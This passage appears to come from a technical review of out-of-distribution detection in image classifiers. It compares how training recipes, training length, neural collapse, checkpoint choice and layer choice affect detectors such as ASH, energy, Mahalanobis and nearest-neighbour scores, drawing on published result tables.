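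SCALE had the best average rank, 5.15 out of 21, with a 95% confidence interval for the average of 4.08 to 6.22. The width of that interval implies that SCALE's rank varied across networks with a standard deviation of about four places. SCALE, ASH, ReAct, DICE and GradNorm performed at or near their best on the baseline, probably because researchers developed them on networks with similar recipes.

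fDBD, which measures how far a feature lies from the classifier's decision boundaries, was steadier. On average, its AUROC was 2.17 points lower than on the baseline, with a standard deviation of 2.38 points, and it still ranked among the top detectors. For checkpoints with strong regularization, Krumpl and colleagues recommend nearest-neighbour distance, relative Mahalanobis or GRAM, which uses features from several layers.

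A detector that uses only the network's output can still be robust. GEN, which uses all the softmax probabilities, hardly got worse as accuracy rose above the baseline, while ReAct and SCALE clearly declined. Testing a particular score is therefore more reliable than judging it by whether it uses features or outputs.

Krumpl and colleagues also tested four ViT-B/16 networks trained only on ImageNet-1K, each with a different recipe: augreg, masked autoencoding, DeiT, or sharpness-aware minimization, an optimizer that favours weights around which the loss changes little. Higher accuracy again did not bring better average detection. Nearest neighbours and relative Mahalanobis performed better than activation shaping. These results agree with those from the ResNets, but four networks are too few to separate the effects of their recipes.

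### Augmentations that help some detectors

OpenOOD (Zhang et al.) reached a more favourable conclusion about augmentation. It compared standard training with six augmentation methods, most of which keep each image's original label. The table shows near-OOD and far-OOD AUROC for softmax probability and ASH.

| Training | Softmax, ImageNet-200 | ASH, ImageNet-200 | Softmax, ImageNet-1K | ASH, ImageNet-1K |
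|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.34 / 90.13 | 82.38 / 93.90 | 76.02 / 85.23 | 78.17 / 95.74 |
| StyleAugment | 80.99 / 88.44 | 80.65 / 93.70 | 75.78 / 85.73 | 78.21 / 94.90 |
| RandAugment | 83.17 / 90.34 | 81.56 / 94.53 | 76.60 / 85.27 | 79.81 / 95.01 |
| AugMix | 83.49 / 90.68 | 82.87 / 94.66 | 77.49 / 86.67 | 82.16 / 96.05 |
| DeepAugment | 81.39 / 88.79 | 80.61 / 93.84 | 76.67 / 86.26 | 79.14 / 93.90 |
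| PixMix | 82.15 / 90.23 | 81.36 / 95.01 | 76.86 / 85.63 | 78.92 / 92.17 |
| RegMixup | 84.13 / 90.81 | 79.38 / 92.74 | 77.04 / 86.31 | 78.45 / 95.35 |

Whether augmentation helps ASH depends on the method, the dataset and whether the OOD data is near or far. All six methods raise ASH's near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K, but five of them lower its far-OOD AUROC there. On ImageNet-200, five of the six lower its near-OOD AUROC. Only AugMix, which blends several altered copies of the same image, improves every entry.

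RegMixup, which adds a loss on mixed images to the ordinary loss on clean ones, can help one detector and hurt another. On ImageNet-200 it raises softmax probability's near-OOD AUROC by 0.8 points and lowers ASH's by 3.0, which widens softmax probability's lead from 1 point to nearly 5. On Krumpl and colleagues' broader average, RegMixup lowers AUROC by about 1 point and mixup lowers it by about 5. Keeping clean images with hard labels in the loss may prevent much of the drop seen with mixup.

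Zhang and colleagues suggest that a network trained on varied images learns to rely more on meaningful features and less on superficial ones that OOD images may share. This could explain AugMix's gains, but they don't test this explanation, and it doesn't account for the lower far-OOD scores.

The two studies are not fully independent. OpenOOD's ImageNet-1K accuracies for AugMix, DeepAugment, PixMix and RegMixup match those of Krumpl and colleagues to within 0.01 points, so both probably used the same public checkpoints. The ImageNet-200 results are independent, because Zhang and colleagues trained those networks themselves.

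Augmentation may matter more if the detector must also accept blurred, restyled or other altered images of known classes. With such images added to the ImageNet-1K ID test data, AugMix raised the near-OOD AUROC of softmax probability from 60.8% to 63.1%. For SHE, which compares features with a stored pattern for each class, near-OOD AUROC rose from 61.2% to 69.7%, but far-OOD AUROC did not change.

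### Repairing a checkpoint or its recipe

If soft targets mainly damage the last layer, retraining that layer with hard targets should help. Xiong and colleagues call this AugDelete:

1. Pass the labelled training images through the network once and store their penultimate features.
2. Retrain W and b on those features with ordinary cross-entropy, without label smoothing or mixup.
3. Use the new layer for both classification and detection.

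AugDelete changes the weights, so it is not strictly post-hoc, but it takes far less compute than training a new network. Using about 10% of the training images gave most of the benefit, and using more than 20% to 30% added little.

The table shows AUROC and FPR95 on ImageNet-1K for torchvision's ResNet-50, averaged over near-OOD and far-OOD data. NNGuide multiplies the energy score by a measure of similarity to nearby training features.

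| Score | v1 | v2 | v2 with AugDelete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 83.0 / 53.0 | 72.8 / 84.8 | 83.1 / 63.1 |
| ASH | 84.0 / 49.6 | 53.5 / 90.6 | 81.7 / 65.1 |
| NNGuide | 86.7 / 44.8 | 65.8 / 72.1 | 77.5 / 58.2 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 80.6 / 52.5 | 79.9 / 55.1 | 79.9 / 55.1 |

ASH's AUROC falls almost to chance on v2, but AugDelete recovers most of it by changing only the last layer. Much of ASH's failure on this network must therefore come from that layer's W and b. Nearest-neighbour distance does not change because AugDelete does not alter the features.

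The repair restores the maximum logit's AUROC to its v1 level, but its FPR95 is still 10 points higher than with v1, so judging by AUROC alone would overstate the repair. After the repair, the maximum logit has the best AUROC of the four scores, while nearest-neighbour distance has the best FPR95. The repaired network keeps most of v2's accuracy advantage, at 80.3% compared with 76.2% for v1.

For people who can train a network from scratch, Xiong and colleagues propose AugRevise. It keeps random erasing and TrivialAugment, removes label smoothing, and computes the loss on both clean and mixed images, as RegMixup does. It also adds a loss term that separates clean images from mixed ones, because evenly mixed images have maximum logits similar to those of OOD images.

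The extra term compares the sum of exponentiated logits for a clean image, V, with the same sum for a mixed image, M. It is smallest when

V / M = 1 / max(λ, 1 − λ).

V should be twice M for an even blend and about 1.11 times M when the second image makes up 10% of the blend. AugRevise finishes by applying AugDelete to the last layer.

These ImageNet-200 results use the maximum logit and a ResNet-18 trained for 100 epochs.

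| Training | AUROC | FPR95 | ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | 87.00 | 46.90 | 86.37 |
| v1 with mixup | 84.00 | 57.81 | 86.87 |
| v1 with RegMixup | 86.97 | 48.03 | 87.58 |
| v2 | 82.78 | 62.47 | 86.74 |
| v2 with AugDelete | 85.57 | 51.87 | 86.68 |
| AugRevise | 87.88 | 41.72 | 87.67 |
| AugRevise with label smoothing | 87.17 | 43.87 | 87.33 |

Adding mixup alone lowers AUROC by 3 points, while RegMixup barely lowers it. The v2 network still scores below v1 after AugDelete, so some of the damage must be in the features. AugRevise improves on v1 in every column.

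On ImageNet-1K, AugRevise raises the maximum logit's AUROC from 83.0% to 84.8%. Its accuracy is 77.7%, which is higher than v1's but 3 points lower than that of v2, which also trained for longer. AugRevise is not clearly better than AugMix. Its best AUROC on that benchmark is 87.2%, with NNGuide, while OpenOOD's AugMix network averages 89.1% with ASH and has almost the same accuracy. Xiong and colleagues did not test AugRevise with ASH on ImageNet-1K, so a fair comparison would run both detectors on both networks.

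### Distillation

Knowledge distillation trains a student network to reproduce a teacher network's outputs. If the student learns from the teacher's probabilities, its targets are soft, as in label smoothing, but they depend on the image. For a husky, the teacher might give "wolf" a probability of 0.2 and "ship" almost zero, whereas label smoothing would give both the same probability. Distillation could shrink the logits as label smoothing does, or it could help detection by teaching the student which classes resemble one another. If the student learns only from the teacher's top label, the targets remain hard.

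None of the comparisons above isolates this effect. DeiT, a transformer designed to train well on ImageNet alone, has versions with and without distillation, but Krumpl and colleagues do not state which they tested. The earlier ViM and NECO results for DeiT-B do not include a matching network that differs only in its teacher, so they cannot show whether distillation caused DeiT's weak scores.

The distilled DeiT has two output heads, which read different feature vectors, and combines their predictions. A feature-space detector must use one vector or join the two, and a score that also uses W must take it from the corresponding head or heads. A published DeiT result may not apply to the distilled version unless it specifies which features the detector used.

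A controlled test of distillation would train the same student without a teacher, with soft teacher labels and with hard teacher labels, keeping the images, augmentation and schedule fixed. It should compare at least one logit-based detector with one distance-based detector.

### What to look up in the training record

The model card or paper may leave out settings that a training script supplies by default, so the full configuration file is the better source. The most useful entries are these:

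| Entry | Why it matters | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Exact name of the weights | "ResNet-50" can mean v1, v2 or many timm recipes | Look for detector results on the same weights |
| Label smoothing, mixup and CutMix | They can reduce ID logits more than OOD logits | Include nearest neighbours or relative Mahalanobis, and consider AugDelete |
| Clean images in the mixup loss | RegMixup did much less damage than mixup | Don't assume that every recipe with mixup behaves alike |
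| Other augmentations | Their effects vary with the detector and the OOD data | Check near-OOD and far-OOD results separately |
| Adversarial training | Strong perturbations lowered both accuracy and AUROC | Record the perturbation type and strength |
| Teacher network | Its labels may be soft or hard, and the student may have two heads | Find out which head the detector should read |
| Later changes to the last layer | Retraining can repair logits without changing the features | Recompute any score that uses W or b |

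Weight decay and weight averaging made little difference in Xiong and colleagues' ResNet-18 tests, but this may not hold for transformers. Weight decay during pretraining affected the Mahalanobis score on Müller and Hein's Vision Transformers.

If the record is missing, a user can compare average confidence with accuracy on held-out ID images. Confidence well below accuracy suggests soft targets. Torchvision v2, for example, has an accuracy of about 81%, so overconfidence alone could produce a calibration error of at most about 19%. Its error is 41%, so its confidence must often be far too low. In Krumpl and colleagues' study, each of the 11 networks with a calibration error above 10% had an average AUROC at least 2.6 points below the baseline's. But good calibration does not guarantee good detection, since the timm D network has a calibration error of only 3% and an AUROC 5.6 points below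 the baseline's.

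## How long to train: collapse, late memorization and detection

Studies disagree about how the length of training affects OOD detection. Xiong and colleagues found that longer training made little difference to their ResNet-18s. Some other studies report that detection improves as features collapse, and others that it peaks well before the final checkpoint. Separating near-OOD from far-OOD results removes part of the disagreement.

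### Why features keep tightening

A classifier makes no training errors once the correct logit is the largest for every training image. The cross-entropy loss is still above zero at that point, so gradient descent keeps changing the weights. Papyan and colleagues call the period after that point the terminal phase of training.

With the last layer fixed, cross-entropy is a convex function of the features, so moving every feature of a class to the class mean never raises the average loss. In the earlier three-class example, the loss is log(1 + 2e⁻ᵐ) when the correct logit exceeds each of the other two by m. Two images with m = 4 and m = 8 have an average loss of 0.018. If both had m = 6, the average would be 0.005, although the classifier is right about both images in either case.

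Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2023), in *Exploring Simple, High Quality Out-of-Distribution Detection with L2 Normalization*, cite a lower bound from earlier theoretical work. If no feature vector is longer than ρ, then

loss ≥ log(1 + (C − 1) exp(−ρ‖W‖√C / (C − 1))).

The loss reaches this bound only when the features have fully collapsed onto a simplex and the classifier weights line up with it. In the three-class example, ρ is 1 and ‖W‖ is 4√3, which gives a bound of 0.005.

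This argument applies only to training images, and test features need not collapse with the training features, as Hui and colleagues found with a ResNet-18. Suppose longer training shrinks the standard deviation of the training features in the three-class example from 0.1 to 0.02, while the features of new ID images keep a standard deviation of 0.1. NC1 on the training set falls from 0.013 to 0.0005. With a Mahalanobis score fitted to the training features, the squared distance of every new input, ID or OOD, becomes 25 times as large, so AUROC does not change. But a threshold that accepts 95% of training images would reject 96% of new ID images.

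### Do OOD features turn away from the class means?

Ben Ammar and colleagues provide one argument for training longer, their observation that the mean OOD feature becomes orthogonal to the ID class means. To follow this on CIFAR-10, they saved networks at regular intervals and computed the average over classes of

|μ_cᵀ μ_OOD| / (‖μ_c‖ ‖μ_OOD‖),

which is 0 at exact orthogonality. They trained a ResNet-18 for 350 epochs and a Vision Transformer for 6,000 steps of 128 images, or about 15 passes through the training set. With CIFAR-100 and SVHN as OOD data, the metric tended towards zero in both networks.

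A detector can fail even when the mean of the OOD features is orthogonal to the class means. Suppose the OOD features in the three-class example were split evenly among the three class means, each shifted from its class mean by only 0.01 in the third direction. Their overall mean would be (0, 0, 0.01), which is orthogonal to all three class means. But ID features vary by ten times that shift in the same direction, so a detector could hardly tell the two groups apart.

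### Strengthening collapse in one part of a network

Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, tried to control collapse directly. They argue that detection benefits from tight classes, while transfer to new classes needs varied features, so one set of features cannot serve both purposes well. Their method splits the network:

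1. An encoder, such as a ResNet-18, produces features for transfer. An extra loss term keeps these features spread out.
2. A projector of two further layers produces features for detection. Its weights form a fixed simplex and never change during training.
3. The projector's output is scaled to length one and goes to the final classifier.

The extra loss for a batch of N encoder features, scaled to unit length as u_n, is

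−(1/N) Σ_n log min_{i≠n} ‖u_n − u_i‖.

Halving the distance between a feature and its nearest neighbour adds log 2 to that feature's term, however close the two already are. The penalty therefore grows without limit as features merge.

Harun and colleagues trained the networks on 100 ImageNet classes for 100 epochs and tested them on eight other datasets. Detection error is the FPR95 of the energy score. Transfer error is the error rate of a new classifier trained on the frozen features to recognize the other dataset's classes. Both are averages, in percent.

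| Network and layer | NC1 | Detection error | Transfer error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-17, projector | 0.393 | 65.10 | 66.36 |
| VGG-17, encoder | 2.175 | 87.62 | 41.85 |
| ResNet-18, projector | 0.341 | 69.70 | 63.08 |
| ResNet-18, encoder | 1.762 | 86.17 | 47.72 |
| ViT-Tiny, projector | 2.748 | 83.16 | 63.53 |
| ViT-Tiny, encoder | 5.769 | 90.89 | 52.63 |

In all three networks, the more collapsed layer detects OOD inputs better and transfers worse. Across the layers of VGG-17, NC1 had a correlation of 0.77 with detection error and −0.60 with transfer error. Harun and colleagues rescaled the errors for each OOD dataset to a 0–1 range before computing these correlations, so they don't measure the size of the effect.

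Layers also differ in ways other than collapse, and NC1 is much less informative for comparing networks than for comparing layers. The table shows six versions of VGG-17, with NC1 measured on the features that enter the classifier.

| Version | NC1 | Detection error |
|---|---|---|
| Wider frozen projector | 0.320 | 69.73 |
| Frozen projector with one layer | 0.375 | 87.37 |
| Full method | 0.393 | 65.10 |
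| Trainable projector | 0.498 | 74.00 |
| Frozen projector without length normalization | 0.579 | 68.93 |
| Ordinary network | 0.766 | 94.92 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is only about 0.26. ViT-Tiny is a clearer exception. An ordinary ViT-Tiny is more collapsed than the projector (NC1 of 2.467 versus 2.748), but its detection error is 7 points higher, at 90.17%. Something other than NC1 must explain the projector's lower error.

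The ordinary networks are also a weak baseline. Random scoring would accept 95% of OOD inputs at this threshold, and with the energy score, VGG-17 accepted 94.9% and ResNet-18 accepted 97.4%. Label smoothing may be partly responsible, since Harun and colleagues used it for all models. They cite evidence that it strengthens collapse, but Xiong and colleagues found that it shrinks ID logits more than OOD logits. A training recipe can therefore strengthen collapse while making a logit-based detector worse.

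### What the first study of early collapse found

Later papers often cite *Inducing Early Neural Collapse in Deep Neural Networks for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Haas, Yolland and Rabus, 2022) but disagree about its conclusion. Ben Ammar and colleagues cite it as showing that collapsed models detect OOD inputs better. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, say it observed that nearly collapsed features harm detection and that L2 normalization partly fixes this.

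The 2022 study's main change was to divide each feature vector by its length before the final layer, during both training and testing. The detector fits a mixture of Gaussians, one per class, to the training features and flags inputs whose features have low density under that mixture. The table shows AUROC over 15 random initializations with CIFAR-10 as ID data. "Lowest" is the worst of the 15.

| Network and training | SVHN, mean | SVHN, lowest | CIFAR-100, mean | ID accuracy |
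|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 60 epochs | 91.2 | 84.8 | 82.4 | 89.8 |
| ResNet-18, 350 epochs | 91.5 | 87.7 | 87.5 | 93.5 |
| ResNet-18, 60 epochs, normalized | 93.8 | 92.4 | 88.1 | 92.7 |
| ResNet-50, 100 epochs | 94.4 | 86.9 | 83.7 | 91.6 |
| ResNet-50, 350 epochs | 95.5 | 90.3 | 87.1 | 93.9 |
| ResNet-50, 100 epochs, normalized | 94.5 | 92.7 | 89.4 | 94.1 |

A ResNet-18 trained for 60 epochs with normalization had better average detection than one trained for 350 epochs without it. A ResNet-50 needed 100 epochs to do so on CIFAR-100, and its SVHN average was still a point lower. The worst initialization improved in every case. After 60 epochs, the ResNet-18's NC1 was 0.17 with normalization and 2.69 without it, so strong collapse and good detection appeared together.

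That doesn't show that the collapse caused the improvement. Over 350 epochs of ordinary training, AUROC had a correlation of −0.894 with a measure of how unequal the angles between class means were, so detection was better when there was more collapse. But an untrained network has neither collapse nor good detection, and almost any sign of learning would correlate with AUROC early in training. Between epochs 150 and 350, the correlation disappeared.

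Haas and colleagues (2022) then tested collapse more directly by training each of the 15 ordinary ResNet-18s for 20 epochs beyond the original 50, once with cross-entropy and once with a loss made only of collapse metrics. After two epochs, AUROC on SVHN had risen by an average of 3.8 points with the collapse loss and 0.8 with cross-entropy. The gain with cross-entropy never exceeded 1.7 points. After five epochs of collapse training, however, AUROC started to fall below its peak for nearly all the models. No single collapse metric tracked AUROC, and neither did their total.

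The 2022 study therefore supports a small amount of additional collapse in a half-trained network, but cautions that "more NC [neural collapse] is not always better". Its 2023 follow-up calls the connection between normalization, collapse and detection unclear. Yang and colleagues' description fits the follow-up better, because the follow-up argues that collapse removes useful information from feature norms.

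In that follow-up, Haas and colleagues (2023) normalize features only before the final layer and use the length before normalization as the OOD score. The loss then doesn't depend on length, so its gradient g is orthogonal to the feature h, and a step of size η directly on the feature would give

‖h − ηg‖² = ‖h‖² + η²‖g‖².

Each such step lengthens the feature vector. Haas and colleagues argue that images with common features receive more consistent updates, so their feature vectors grow longest. After a ResNet-18 had trained on CIFAR-10 for 60 epochs, its feature norm detected SVHN images as out-of-distribution with an AUROC of 97.4% and CIFAR-100 images with an AUROC of 88.7%.

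Their account of what happens without normalization is less certain, because collapse doesn't determine the length of OOD features, which could stay shorter than ID features. Park and colleagues found that ID features were longer, which is consistent with this possibility, but Haas and colleagues point out that the result relied on 800 epochs of training and an additional network head.

Normalization has different effects when applied elsewhere. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies feature collapse in LogitNorm and proposes another training objective.

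### When the network memorizes atypical images

The best evidence for stopping early comes from *Unleashing Mask* by Zhu, Li and colleagues (2023). They tracked the energy score's FPR95 while training on CIFAR-10. It was lowest around epoch 60 and had risen by the final checkpoint at epoch 100. An earlier checkpoint also beat the last one with other learning-rate schedules and architectures, and with CIFAR-100 as ID data. The test loss was still falling, so ordinary overfitting does not explain why detection got worse.

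Zhu and colleagues attribute the drop in detection later in training to atypical training images, such as a familiar animal in an odd pose or against a confusing background. Around epoch 60, the network still misclassified these images, which lay close to its decision boundaries. Fitting them later in training made the network more confident about both ID and OOD images, and the two sets of energy scores overlapped more.

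Their remedy, Unleashing Mask, makes a finished network forget some of what it learned last:

1. Switch off a small random share of the weights. The damaged network tends to misclassify atypical images first.
2. Record its average training loss, ℓ*, as a target.
3. Fine-tune the original network to minimize |ℓ − ℓ*|, where ℓ is its current loss.

If the target loss is 0.10 and the current loss is 0.02, fine-tuning raises the loss, then lowers it again if it overshoots to 0.15. A variant called UMAP keeps the weights fixed and learns which ones to switch off for detection, so the full network can still classify with its original accuracy.

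| ID data and method | AUROC | FPR95 | ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, energy | 92.07 | 42.69 | 94.01 |
| CIFAR-10, with Unleashing Mask | 93.73 | 33.29 | 92.80 |
| CIFAR-10, with UMAP | 93.97 | 30.71 | 94.01 |
| CIFAR-100, energy | 76.29 | 78.46 | 74.86 |
| CIFAR-100, with Unleashing Mask | 76.22 | 74.05 | 64.55 |
| CIFAR-100, with UMAP | 75.57 | 72.21 | 74.86 |

On CIFAR-100, forgetting lowers accuracy by 10 points and doesn't improve AUROC. Many of the dataset's atypical images probably carry information the classifier needs.

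The CIFAR-10 gains also depend on the OOD data. Unleashing Mask lowered FPR95 from 57.1% to 41.6% on Textures and from 59.1% to 46.3% on iNaturalist. With CIFAR-100 as near-OOD data, FPR95 stayed at 54.6% and AUROC fell slightly.

These results show that a higher training loss can help the energy score, but they are weaker evidence about memorization. The target applies to the average loss over all images, so fine-tuning could also help by making the network less confident overall. However, Zhu and colleagues found that their method had a lower FPR95 than early stopping, dropout or weight decay.

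### Training on a single visual domain

Yang and colleagues describe another way training can hurt detection. In a dataset of tissue slides, the images come from similar equipment and look similar. These shared properties do not help separate one tissue type from another, so cross-entropy does not train the network to represent them, and weight decay and colour augmentation suppress them. After training, a satellite photograph may differ very little from a tissue slide in feature space, because the network has suppressed the directions that would separate them.

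They measure this with effective rank, the exponential of the entropy of the covariance eigenvalues after they are scaled to sum to one. Effective rank is 10 for ten equal eigenvalues and near 1 when a single eigenvalue dominates. In six of their eight datasets, a ResNet-50's effective rank was between 0.86 and 1.15 times the number of classes. The other two datasets, photographs of rocks and of rubbish, varied more within each class and kept a much higher effective rank.

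Shrinkage can also weaken the Mahalanobis score, even though the score divides by the ID variance in each direction, because implementations often add a small constant to the variances to keep the matrix inverse stable. In the three-class example, shrinking the third coordinate tenfold for all inputs leaves input A's distance in that direction at 64 if no constant is added. With a constant of 0.001, the distance falls from 58 to 6. Yang and colleagues' theoretical argument covers this regularized version.

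The table shows Mahalanobis FPR95 averaged over the eight datasets. In-domain OOD inputs are the same kind of image as the training data but belong to new classes, while out-of-domain inputs come from unrelated datasets. OOD is the positive class, as in OpenOOD.

| Network | Out-of-domain | In-domain |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, frozen | 1.09 | 81.21 |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned | 22.30 | 68.30 |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned | 25.55 | 70.12 |
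| ResNet-50, teacher-guided | 13.94 | 59.07 |

Fine-tuning DINOv2 improved detection of new classes by 13 points but made detection of other domains much worse. Effective rank fell during fine-tuning while FPR95 rose overall.

The teacher-guided network learns the usual labels and also learns to predict a frozen DINOv2's features, minus the directions that separate the class means. This raised effective rank in 39 of 40 data splits and lowered both error rates. But the ResNet-50 also learned from a much more broadly trained network, so the higher rank may not fully explain the lower error rates. DINOv2 may also have been trained on images like those in the standard OOD sets, so Yang and colleagues added chest X-rays.

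Ordinary training preserved some of the signal. In 38 of 40 splits, the average OOD feature still had more energy outside the class subspace than the average ID feature.

### Which disagreements remain

The studies measured different things, often with different detectors.

| Study | Score | ID data | OOD data | Measure of collapse or training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben Ammar and colleagues | Angle to OOD mean | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, SVHN | Training time |
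| Haas and colleagues (2022) | Gaussian mixture | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet, SVHN | NC1 from 0.15 to 2.7 at 60 epochs |
| Harun and colleagues | Energy | 100 ImageNet classes | Eight mixed datasets | NC1 from 0.32 to 5.8 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Mostly energy | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | Mostly far-OOD | Training loss |
| Yang and colleagues | Eight scores | Eight single-domain datasets | In-domain and out-of-domain | Effective rank |

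Harun and colleagues compared layers and designs after a fixed 100 epochs. Their results don't show what another 100 epochs would do, so they don't contradict the case for stopping early.

In three experiments, more training on the ID labels favoured near-OOD detection over far-OOD detection. Going from 60 to 350 epochs raised the ordinary ResNet-18's AUROC by 5.1 points on CIFAR-100 (near-OOD) but by only 0.3 on SVHN (far-OOD). In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, undoing late learning improved far-OOD detection but left near-OOD detection unchanged. Fine-tuning DINOv2 improved detection of new classes from the same domain but worsened detection of inputs from other domains. This pattern is plausible because learning finer distinctions between known classes can help a model recognize a similar new one, but the three experiments used different scores and none was designed to test for the pattern.

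Harun and colleagues improved the energy score by tightening features, but Yang and colleagues spread features out on ResNet-50 and improved it from 52.7% to 41.7% on out-of-domain inputs. The variety of the ID images may explain this conflict, but neither group tested its method on the other's kind of data.

In these results, no NC1 threshold transfers between models. An ordinary VGG-17 with an NC1 of 0.77 accepted 95% of OOD inputs, while a ViT-Tiny projector with an NC1 of 2.75 accepted 83%. Even within VGG-17, a projector with an NC1 of 0.375 did far worse than one at 0.393. NC1 is useful for following a single training run, where the architecture, the classes and the way NC1 is calculated stay the same.

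### Choosing a checkpoint

Anyone who controls the training can save several checkpoints and compare them:

1. Save one every 5% to 10% of the run, one before and after each drop in learning rate, and one when training error first reaches zero. When fine-tuning, keep the starting weights too.
2. For each checkpoint, record ID accuracy and loss on held-out images, and NC1 on both training and held-out images.
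3. Compute AUROC and FPR95 for at least one logit-based and one distance-based score, with separate near-OOD and far-OOD validation sets. Refit class means, covariances and any clipping thresholds each time.
4. Decide in advance how much accuracy you can give up, perhaps half a point, and compare only the checkpoints within that limit.
5. Choose from a stretch of good checkpoints, not a single spike, and measure the final result on OOD data that played no part in the choice.

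Late decline means OOD results get worse over several consecutive checkpoints while ID accuracy holds steady or improves. A single worse checkpoint is weak evidence because, with 1,000 OOD images and an FPR95 of 40%, sampling error alone is about 1.5 points.

| Pattern late in training | Possible cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Energy gets worse, but a distance-based score does not | Growing confidence on OOD images | Use the distance-based score or an earlier checkpoint |
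| Far-OOD detection gets worse while near-OOD detection improves | Loss of directions that the ID classes do not need | Add a detector that reads the frozen pretrained network |
| NC1 falls on training images but not on held-out ones | Tightening that does not extend to new images | Set thresholds on held-out images |
| Results go up and down without a trend | Noise | Choose by accuracy |

Learning-rate schedules complicate comparisons of training length. In the 2022 study by Haas and colleagues, lowering the learning rate at epoch 150 raised both accuracy and AUROC, so a checkpoint saved just before such a drop can look worse than a shorter run that finished its schedule. If an intermediate checkpoint looks best, it is worth training a new network with a complete schedule of about that length.

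Random initialization can matter as much as the number of epochs. After 350 epochs, the SVHN AUROCs of the 15 ordinary ResNet-18s in that study ranged from 87.7% to 94.9%, while the averages at 60 and 350 epochs differed by only 0.3 points. Where compute allows, two or three shorter runs with different seeds may therefore be better than one very long run.

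## Which layer to read

A detector can read any layer of a given checkpoint. Most of the detectors discussed so far read the penultimate features, which training has shaped to separate the ID classes. Earlier layers may represent properties of an unfamiliar image that later layers discard. But earlier layers also represent many properties that vary just as much among familiar images, so reading them doesn't necessarily improve detection.

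### The tunnel effect

Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Tunnel Effect*, studied how features change from layer to layer in deep image classifiers, including a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10. They measured each layer in two ways:

- Probe accuracy: freeze the network, train a linear classifier on the layer's features and record its accuracy.
- Numerical rank: compute the covariance of the features and count the singular values above a small fraction of the largest.

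Probe accuracy on the training classes rose through the early layers and levelled off well before the output, while the rank of the features dropped steeply in the later layers. Masarczyk and colleagues call these later layers the tunnel, which compresses features that a linear classifier can already separate.

They then trained probes to recognize ten classes from CIFAR-100, using the features of networks trained on CIFAR-10. The probes' accuracy fell inside the tunnel, along with the rank. This is plausible because ten ID classes need only nine dimensions to form the simplex of neural collapse. If later layers remove most of the other dimensions, new classes that differed along them become hard to tell apart.

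The tunnel appeared early in training, so stopping a run somewhat sooner may not avoid it. Deeper networks had longer tunnels, and training on more classes shortened them.

Numerical rank differs from the effective rank that Yang and colleagues used in their work on single-domain datasets, so a layer can look compressed by one measure and not by the other. Suppose a covariance matrix has ten eigenvalues of 1 and ninety of 0.002. With a cutoff at one thousandth of the largest eigenvalue, its numerical rank is 100, but its effective rank is about 11.

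Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024) found in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* that the tunnel effect is not universal. They trained VGG-style networks, ResNets and Vision Transformers under different conditions, then fitted linear probes to their layers on several other datasets. Training on high-resolution images with many classes greatly reduced the compression. With the architecture and ID dataset fixed, a network trained on 32-pixel images had a longer tunnel than one trained on 224-pixel images. Augmentation also weakened the effect. Architecture mattered too, but the type of architecture alone was not enough to predict how strong the tunnel would be.

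A small network trained on CIFAR-10 is a poor guide to an ImageNet classifier, because CIFAR-10's low resolution and small number of classes both favour a long tunnel.

### From transfer to detection

Both studies measure transfer, although they use the term "out-of-distribution". Their probes learn from labelled examples of the new classes. A post-hoc detector has no such examples and must separate the new classes from the ID classes, not from one another.

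A layer can be good at OOD detection and bad at transfer, or the reverse. If it mapped every OOD image to the same point, far from all ID features, detection would be perfect and transfer impossible. If it placed each new class in its own tight cluster close to an ID class, a probe could learn to separate the new classes, but a distance-based detector might classify all their images as ID. In Harun and colleagues' later experiments, described in the previous section, more collapsed layers also detected OOD inputs better and transferred worse.

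Three measurements on every layer of the same network would link the two subjects:

1. The accuracy of a probe that separates the new classes from one another.
2. The accuracy of a probe that separates ID from OOD images, trained with labelled examples of both.
3. The AUROC of a detector fitted only to ID features from that layer.

If the second value is high and the third is low, the layer contains the necessary information but the detector doesn't use it. If both values drop inside the tunnel, the later layers have probably removed information that detection needs. Repeating the measurements across resolutions and class counts would show whether tunnel length predicts the best layer for detection.

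### Detection from intermediate layers

Direct evidence on detection suggests that the best layer depends on the kind of OOD image. In *MOOD*, Lin, Roy and Li (2021) attached classifiers at several depths of a convolutional network. They estimated each image's complexity from its compressed file size and sent simple images to an early classifier, where OOD images could be detected without running the rest of the network. This way of choosing a layer needs no OOD data, but it does need trained intermediate classifiers.

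*Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2025) also found useful signals in intermediate layers. It added an energy-based contrastive loss to those layers during training and combined the responses of several layers into one score. This improved detection, but the extra loss changes the network, so the result doesn't show how much detection would improve on an existing checkpoint.

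*Mysteries of the Deep* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025) selects complementary layers from pretrained models without retraining them, using an entropy criterion that needs no OOD data. It reports improvements over earlier training-free methods of up to 10% on far-OOD benchmarks and over 7% on near-OOD benchmarks. These are the largest gains, so a typical network may gain much less.

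Krumpl and colleagues found that the choice of training recipe for their 56 ResNet-50s often affected detection most on images that look very unlike ImageNet, such as handwritten digits and synthetic patterns. They suggest that the final layer may have discarded the simple visual differences that identify such images, and cite earlier work in which simple OOD tasks were often easier to solve using early layers.

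### Why adding layers can make detection worse

A detector that reads several layers also needs a weight for each one. Suppose one layer's score is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 for both ID and OOD inputs, and its mean is 2 higher for OOD inputs. Its AUROC is then 92%. Averaging it with scores from three independent layers that contain no signal lowers the AUROC to 76%. If four independent layers instead each have a mean difference of 1, each has an AUROC of 76% alone, and their average has an AUROC of 92%.

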